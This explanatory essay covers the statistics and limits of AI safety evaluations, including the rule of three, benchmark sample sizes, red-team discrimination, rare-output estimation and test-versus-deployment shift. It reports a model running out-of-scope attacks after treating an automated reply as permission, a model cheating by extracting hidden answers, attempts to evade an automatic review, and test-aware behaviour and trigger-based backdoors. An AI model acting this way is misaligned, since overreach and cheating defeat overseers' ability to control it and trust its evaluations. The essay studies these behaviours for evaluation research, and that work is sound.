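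Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have said no, so the attack rate partly reflects the automated reply.

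The simulation protected the public but made the result harder to interpret. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It therefore concludes only that the model could possibly attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

A test under more typical conditions ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results may well be right, because one test measured behaviour during ordinary coding work and the other during a hacking task with the filters off. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's test, and it did much worse.

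### How the measuring procedure changes the answer

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. This was difficult because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one software task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

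METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the same recorded attempts give an estimate above 270 hours, more than twenty times as long and far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the affected attempts gives 71 hours, but it also removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

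The right rule depends on the claim. An answer Sol stole from the test files is no evidence that it could do a researcher's work. But breaking into those files is a relevant skill when assessing what Sol might do to a company's computers, so a worst-case assessor shouldn't score it as zero. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

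AISI found that every model it tested, not only Sol, sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for Sol as 12.6%. METR believes that the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can also affect how often a model cheats, so another assessor using the same tasks might get a different rate.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published a month before METR's report, points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Testing an agent that way leaves out the harness, and with it much of what the agent can do. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, the company's own harness. Such a guide makes a model less likely to fail because an outsider configured it badly, but the assessor then depends on the developer to say what a good configuration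 is.

The budget can matter as much as the scoring rule. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made recent progress look about 60% faster, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score. METR (2026) similarly argues in a note that a raw score is fine where extra spending barely changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending where it improves the score.

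### Where the analogy with a load test fails

A wing that holds 150% of its limit load in a test is at least that strong. The safety claim for the wing needs only this lower bound, because extra strength does no harm. Capability tests of an AI system also give a lower bound, but a safety claim for the system needs an upper bound on its capability.

Let C be the most that a model could do under any method an attacker might use, and let S be the score an assessor obtains with one method. If the scoring is sound, then

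S ≤ C.

Trying more methods and keeping the best score may bring S closer to C, but it doesn't put an upper bound on C. Showing that a model can't carry out an attack of difficulty T requires showing that C < T, which failed attempts alone can't do. By contrast, once GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, no further tests with a better harness were needed to show that it could.

Tests of safeguards look more like the wing test. The attack corresponds to the load, and a safeguard that withstands it has shown some strength. But the conclusion that a wing will hold in service because it held in the test also assumed that engineers know the largest load it will meet in service, and that a wing that survives one load will survive every smaller one.

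The strength of attacks on an AI system has no known maximum. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests, and the technique worked against the best-defended systems. A developer whose safeguards had withstood every earlier attack had not measured how well they would withstand this one. The problem grows for open-weight models, because people can keep the weights for years while computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. The multimillion-dollar attacker in OpenAI's study was a reasonable worst case for 2025, but the same money will probably buy a stronger attack later.

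Loads can be ranked in a few respects. An agent that solved a task after 10 million tokens would also have solved it with a limit of 100 million, so a larger budget covers the smaller ones. Task length gives a rougher ranking. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but AISI notes that they struggle with some tasks that are quick for humans and easily complete some that humans find hard. Ranking models by recency is also unreliable, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

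No such order exists for prompts. A model might refuse an elaborate request that an expert spent a week refining, then comply with a plain one in the middle of a routine coding job. Refusing the first doesn't imply that it will refuse the second, because a prompt that took more effort to write isn't necessarily more likely to succeed. An assessor who has tried the most sophisticated attacks therefore still has to try the simple ones.

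### Can a safety margin still be argued?

Engineers don't know the exact maximum load on a wing either, so they add a factor of safety. An assessor could similarly measure what a model can do, estimate how much more it could do with better elicitation, and accept the safety claim only if the total is well below the dangerous level. This might make it likely that C is below T, but it wouldn't prove it.

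The argument is most convincing where extra effort no longer improves results. In OpenAI's study, the additional methods raised scores on cyber tasks by at most four points, and having several copies of the model vote on biology questions made no improvement. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested reached a plateau within its usual budget. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model can solve harder tasks with a larger budget. If several quite different methods level off at the same score, it is reasonable to expect little improvement from the next one.

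The curves for the newest agents often haven't levelled off. The sevenfold rise from 2 to 14 hours on AISI's cyber tasks came from a larger token budget alone, without a better harness or further training. An assessor who had measured 2 hours and applied the aircraft factor of 1.5 would have allowed for 3 hours. Another twentyfold increase in the budget would bring it to a billion tokens per task, which one recent model has already used in a test by the research group Epoch AI. Nobody knows whether the horizon would grow sevenfold again, to 98 hours.

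Forecasts over time have also been inaccurate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more for judging the longest horizons. These results and the failed prediction about Zero Energy suggest that a margin based on past trends needs to be wide and that assessors should recheck it with each new model.

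A margin could also come from the advantages assessors have over real attackers. Assessors get models without safeguards, and they usually know more than a novice. Wallace and colleagues note that just assembling some of their biology training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. If assessors fail even with these advantages, most attackers should fail too, at least for a while.

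Open-weight models give a way to estimate how long. An attacker who can't get an unfiltered version of the best model can download a weaker one, and in 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. That ratio is higher than the safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft, but it lasts only until the next open-weight models catch up. The delay has also shrunk since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the later jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

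The difference in budget between assessors and attackers matters less than it used to. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and Engadget reports that its fastest run cost about $50. An attacker who obtained an unfiltered copy could afford many attempts and could guide the agent by hand, which AISI didn't do.

Real targets provide some margin. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, although it thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular describes testing the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and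 all of the hardest ones, but it found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that Sol had missed. These results are again lower bounds on the model's capability, and they come from one harness and one set of challenges.

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on a different comparison, with open-weight models that attackers already had. On most of the biology tests, some existing model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so the release seemed to add little risk. If anything, the comparison overstated the added risk, because the researchers had fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the other models. But if every developer argues this way, successive releases can move towards a dangerous level of capability even though each is only slightly more capable than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute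 risk.

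## How many clean trials does a claim about rare failures need?

No single prompt represents the worst case, so assessors often run a system many times and count how often the harmful behavior occurs. Even if it never occurs, the true rate may be above zero, but a short calculation gives the highest rate consistent with zero observed failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants the rate at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

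(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper confidence bound because, if the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

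With 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 10 million times a day, up to about 3,000 failures a day remain possible, even if the test resembled real use perfectly. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the assessor would need 30 million clean trials, or three days' worth of real use.

Many AI tests are much smaller. In the AISI runs of July 2026, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs. Even if the runs had been independent and the five models had shared one failure rate, that rate could have been as high as 6.6%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra as reporting that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples. It notes that 2,000 runs per model typically show no failure, "but zero is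 not a rate". By the rule of three, 2,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.15%.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For the system with 10 million daily uses, one failure in 10,000 trials would be consistent with up to about 4,700 failures a day.

### Failure rates near one in a billion

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Critical systems on airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the combined risk is higher.

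Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period without failures implies about the future. The answer depends partly on the assessor's prior, meaning their beliefs about the failure rate before the test. For a prior that represents near-total ignorance, the chance that a system with t₀ failure-free hours will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. It would need a billion hours of clean testing to have an even chance of running a billion more, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

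The same formula is approximately right for trials. After 10,000 clean trials, a model would have an even chance of passing 10,000 more, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through a day of 10 million uses without a failure.

An assessor with good reasons to trust a system can start from a more favourable prior. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

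A developer's track record usually can't justify such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the assessor started with no view about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh product falls short.

Fixing faults as they appear makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and removing each of them helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired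 program for a long time without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

They also checked whether testers could extrapolate from the trend as they removed bugs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing. They found testing more feasible for systems that receive inputs rarely and run quickly. If a system gets one input a day in service and testers can check each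 input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure falls to 1.3 years. A chatbot is easier to test than a flight computer in this respect, because assessors can send prompts to many copies at once.

Driverless cars face the same problem on public roads. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To find how many miles n a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is at least that safe, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, used the formula

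n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving a mile without a fatal crash. At 95% confidence this gives 275 million miles, the same as dividing 3 by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

That calculation assumes there are no deaths. If the cars do have fatal crashes, and researchers want to know the rate to within 20%, they would have to observe about 96 deaths, however rare deaths are. At the death rate for human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A few million miles without an injury could demonstrate an acceptable injury rate, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. But Kalra and Paddock expect real cars to cause some injuries, and conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety for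 either deaths or injuries.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What is a clean benchmark result worth?

Kaur's July 2026 preprint applies this reasoning to AI safety benchmarks. It examines how much a clean result should change an assessor's mind about whether the model is unsafe, with a harm rate of p, or acceptable, with a lower rate of rp. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5, because the most common claim in safety reports is a 50% reduction in harm.

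The likelihood ratio is the chance that an unsafe model gives a clean result, divided by the chance that an acceptable one does:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

If Λ is close to 1, the result hardly helps, because both models were about equally likely to produce it. For example, AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. An unsafe model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all of them 59% of the time, and an acceptable model that fails once in 2,000 would do so 77% of the time. Λ is therefore 0.77. An assessor who began with even odds should lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

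The same benchmark is much more useful for common harms. If the unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts and the acceptable one once in 200, Λ is 0.07, and the assessor's probability that the model is unsafe should fall from 50% to 7%.

How small Λ has to be depends on the costs of a mistake. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as costly as delaying an acceptable one. Λ must then be 0.01 or less. If τ is the required value of Λ, the number of trials is approximately

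n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

Kaur's sample sizes, for r = 0.5, are as follows. The top row comes from the rule of three and doesn't depend on r.

| What a clean result would achieve | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
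| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The eight test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. The largest could meet every standard in the table for harms at 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000 it could only halve the odds, and for rarer harms it meets none of the standards. Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. An assessor would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a developer has halved a harm rate of 1%.

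If an assessor can afford at most N trials, the same formula gives the lowest unsafe rate that a clean benchmark could address:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the limit of what is feasible. For an assessor who only wants to halve the odds, the boundary is then about 1.4 in 100,000. If the trials are independent and the scoring rule stays fixed, no benchmark within that limit can halve the odds for rarer harms, whatever its prompts. For a regulator who needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100, the boundary rises to about 1 in 11,000. Kaur concludes that, for harms below the boundary, developers should stop building bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

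A single failure is sometimes weaker evidence than a clean result. On a 520-prompt benchmark, an unsafe model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 should produce about five failures, so seeing only one is evidence that the model is acceptable. If the unsafe model's harm rate is below about 1 in 750, one failure is more informative than none.

The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions that Kaur based on sparse published estimates. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well. The choice of r matters less, since the number of trials needed would only halve even if the acceptable model never failed.

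The limit of 100,000 trials also depends on the type of test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used an evaluation size of a million on school-level maths problems, which software can score. Long agent tasks are much more expensive. If each run cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network did, 100,000 runs would cost $16.8 million.

### When many prompts make one trial

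The calculations so far assume independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse a close paraphrase too, so the paraphrase adds little information.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate after a clean result would rise from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

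Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a related problem. Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were bad. An outsider can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a bad response, but not the share of responses that are bad, which matters more to users. Among nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials, and none with enough information to correct for correlation.

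If assessors run each prompt only once, they may miss prompts that fail occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment that collected 100 responses to each prompt at each setting. The estimated failure rates began near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. In the calibration experiment, which used a small Google model, about 5.5% of responses failed even at the setting meant to make the output least random.

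When an expert adapts each attempt to the previous reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

This means some realistic claims take a great deal of work to check. The first section's example claim was that skilled people given a week each would get working intrusion code in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. If each attempt is a week-long campaign, the rule of three requires 30,000 clean campaigns, or nearly 600 years of skilled work.

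### Telling unsafe models from safe ones

Sometimes a few campaigns can replace thousands of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure draws out the harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for n clean campaigns is then

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur describes a red team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Two independent failures give 1/81, and three give 1/729. A benchmark for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to match one failed red-team campaign.

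Suppose another red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Its failure gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Five failures give about 1/7.6, which is weaker evidence than one failure by the other team. If a red team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failures would provide no evidence. Kaur therefore thinks evaluators shouldn't judge a procedure by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Both teams succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but the first is much better at distinguishing them from acceptable ones.

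Kaur measures this discrimination in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. Each clean campaign contributes

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]| bits,

or 3.17 for the team with rates of 90% and 10%, and 0.58 for the other.

To measure q₁, assessors need a positive control, a reference model known to have the fault or capability. If a red team can't find the fault there, its failure to find one in a new model is weak evidence that none exists. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that assessors already have good reason to consider acceptable.

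Assessors also need enough trials on these reference models. To show with 95% confidence that q₁ is at least 90%, a red team would have to succeed in 29 campaigns out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that q₀ is at most 10% would take another 29 campaigns, all clean. This is still far less work than running thousands of campaigns, and assessors could reuse the result as long as the procedure stayed the same.

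The reference model also has to resemble the model under test. Developers often create a positive control by training a fault into a model, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Similarly, if the model under test recognises tests and behaves better in them while the reference model doesn't, the measured q₁ will be too high.

Discrimination helps most with claims about attackers, where "unsafe" means that a skilled person can usually get the harmful output. It helps less with a fault that appears once in a million ordinary uses for no known reason, because no red team can reach a q₁ of 90% without some idea of what triggers the fault.

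### Forecasting from near misses

A clean result can contain more information than the count of zero failures. Some queries may have come close to producing a harmful answer, and researchers can try to extrapolate from them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful output. They estimate it by asking the same query many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to each next token. Then they look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

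In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 22,000 chance of causing a failure, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 150 chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −10 and −5. If the logarithm keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will cause a failure about 8% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 29% of the time. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures.

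Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, then extend the line to make the forecast. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima. For many distributions, the far tail approaches one of several known shapes, and the straight line corresponds to the shape called the Gumbel.

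The researchers tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When the method forecast the probability for the most dangerous query, 72% of its forecasts across all settings were within a factor of ten of the truth, as were 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

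Some of the forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the experiments used a convenient proxy, the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

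The forecast assumes that the ten highest scores already lie in the part of the tail where the straight line holds. A secret password that switches on harmful behaviour would break this assumption, because queries without the password might show no sign of it. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. They checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test. One day of 10 million uses is already a thousand times a test of 10,000 queries, so a forecast for a whole year would go well beyond what they checked.

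*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a follow-up from May 2026, tries to make the assumption about the tail more accurate by changing the model. It describes splitting the training tasks at random into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment, then training the model so that the forecast from the small set matches the worst case in the large one. An outside assessor would still need to check the forecasts on new tasks, since a model could learn to be predictable only on tasks like those it trained on.

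### Making rare failures common enough to count

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to sample where failures are common and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose researchers alter a model so that a particular harmful answer becomes 100 times as likely. Each time that answer appears, they count it as one hundredth of a failure. The average across all samples estimates the original model's failure rate, and takes far fewer samples than testing the original model directly.

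In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined the general problem as estimating the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling. They tested two methods on small language models. Importance sampling searched for inputs that led to the rare output, while the other method extrapolated from the model's internal activity. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

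Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both importance sampling and extrapolation for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The importance sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned exactly zero. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest outputs. This method splits the model's internal activity into components and recombines them as if they were independent, which they may not be.

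Parulekar and Liu break one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method starts with many internal states of the model and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target output. It discards those below a cut-off, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats this with a higher cut-off each time. If a tenth of the states pass at each of eight cut-offs, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Each stage only has to measure a one-in-ten chance, so the method doesn't require waiting for a one-in-100-million event.

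Parulekar and Liu could check their estimates because Wu and Hilton had already run each model on more than four billion random inputs. On average, the new method was closer to the truth than the older extrapolation, though its errors varied more from one output to another. Some estimates were much too low because the method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of internal states, and the real tail had a different shape. Parulekar and Liu point out that an assessor worried about catastrophes may prefer the older method because it tends to overestimate the risk. The models tested had only one, two or four layers, and the "failure" was a single next token, which is much simpler than a harmful conversation with a frontier model.

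Researchers have also applied importance sampling to longer outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes shifting a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampling harmful answers from it, and weighting them to estimate how often the original model would give them. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 30,000 clean responses to show that the rate was no higher than that. However, if the original model sometimes fails in a way the unsafe version almost never does, the 500 samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Each estimate also covers only one query, so the assessor still has to decide which queries to check.

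## Do results on test inputs carry over to real use?

The bounds in the previous section hold only for inputs like those in the test. If real inputs differ, a system can fail far more often in use than those bounds allow. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test and changed its behaviour, but a difference in conditions can be enough to cause failures on its own. Car bodies and cladding panels have passed tests and then performed badly under conditions that were only slightly different.

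### A good rating on the driver's side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-test organisation, introduced a test in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour with only the outer quarter of its front. This kind of crash bypasses the car's main front structure. IIHS put the barrier on the driver's side because every car has a driver but many have no passenger. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those earned a "good" rating.

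In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. Only one would have been rated good again. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure reached 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and its door came open.

The driver-side ratings were accurate, but applying them to a passenger required assuming that the car was equally strong on both sides. Looking at the car wasn't enough to check this, because the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 appeared symmetrical with their bumper covers off but crumpled much further on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks the manufacturers probably used a different material, or a few extra millimetres of material, on the driver's side only. Structure was only part of the explanation. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison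 of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, found that some passenger dummies recorded higher forces on their outer legs than the driver dummies did.

The same assumption seemed to hold for an older test, which hits 40% of the car's front. IIHS ran that test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Countries where the driver sits on the right also run it, so companies selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the narrower test. IIHS added a passenger-side version of the narrower test in 2017, and FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs in a new round earned good ratings.

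### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, and killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because of the cladding, panels made by Arconic with a polyethylene core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet the panels on flat, or a specialist firm could fold them into "cassettes" that hung on hidden rails, the form used at Grenfell Tower.

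The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) traces how those panels reached the market. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested the panels for Arconic in both riveted and cassette form. The riveted panels appeared to reach Class B in the European fire rating. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat. Arconic treated this as a freak result and told customers that the panel was Class B in either form.

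Folding a panel into a cassette means cutting into its aluminium skin, which exposes more of the core. Cassettes can also trap molten polyethylene and deform more easily in a fire. Even the riveted result was doubtful, because the laboratory left an air gap of at least 50 mm behind the panels. Later tests used a more realistic 20 mm. An Arconic manager later wrote in an internal email that the company had got its pass by "arranging" the system.

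The British Board of Agrément (BBA), an outside certification body, didn't catch any of this. Its 2008 certificate covered the panel without distinguishing between the two forms. Arconic had sent it only the riveted result, and the Inquiry concluded that the company had deliberately hidden the other one. But the laboratory's classification report stated that Class B applied only to the riveted form. The BBA's project manager considered the fixing irrelevant because he was assessing the panel as it left the factory. No building uses an unfixed panel, and the European test can't be run on one. Someone certifying an AI model makes a similar choice if the certificate doesn't mention the different harnesses the model will run in.

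The insulation behind such panels had similar problems. The Inquiry found, as quoted by The Independent, that Celotex tested a wall in 2014 with fire-resistant boards in critical places, and the test report left them out. Its rival Kingspan claimed that its K15 insulation was suitable for any building over 18 metres because it had been part of a wall that passed. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* quotes the Inquiry as saying that results from this type of test apply only to the particular wall tested. Kingspan relied on a single test from 2005, and the wall in it was not typical, according to Echo Live's *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?* ITV News' *Insulation product used on Grenfell Tower failed 2007 fire test, inquiry hears* (2020) reports that Kingspan withdrew the test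 after deciding that K15 made in 2005 did not represent what it had sold since 2006.

### How much worse can use be than the test?

Let Q(x) be the share of test inputs of kind x, and P(x) the share of real inputs of that kind. Let h(x) be the chance that the AI system does harm when it gets such an input. The harm rate in the test is the sum of Q(x) × h(x) over all kinds, and the harm rate in real use is the sum of P(x) × h(x).

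A clean test limits only the first sum. Kaur points out that it places no upper limit at all on the second unless somebody adds an assumption linking P to Q. One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than M times as common in use as in the test, so that P(x) ≤ M × Q(x) for every x. Then

harm rate in use = Σ P(x) h(x) ≤ M × Σ Q(x) h(x) = M × harm rate in the test.

Suppose 10,000 trials without harm have put the harm rate in the test below 0.03%, by the rule of three. Requests in Spanish made up 0.1% of the test but will make up 10% of use. They are 100 times as common in use, and other requests are slightly less common, so M is 100 and the bound on the harm rate in use is 3%. At 10 million uses a day, this raises the upper bound on daily failures from 3,000 to 300,000.

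The system could be that bad. If it failed on 30% of Spanish requests and on no others, its harm rate would be 0.03% in the test and 3% in use. The test would contain only about ten Spanish requests, so there is a 5% chance that it would find no failures.

To bring the bound back to 0.03% with the same mix of prompts, the assessor would need a million clean trials. But if the assessor changes the mix so that Spanish makes up 10% of the test as well, M falls to 1 and 10,000 trials are enough. This is a good reason to ask a developer, before writing the test, for a breakdown of how people use its product.

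If a kind of input never appears in the test, no finite M exists and the calculation gives no bound. Passenger-side crashes were missing from the crash test until 2016. The calculation also assumes that the system fails equally often on Spanish requests in the test and in use. That could be false if the test's requests are tidy translations and real ones are full of slang, and the assessor would then have to split the category further. The assessor has to stop splitting at some point and defend the assumption that the requests within each category are similar enough.

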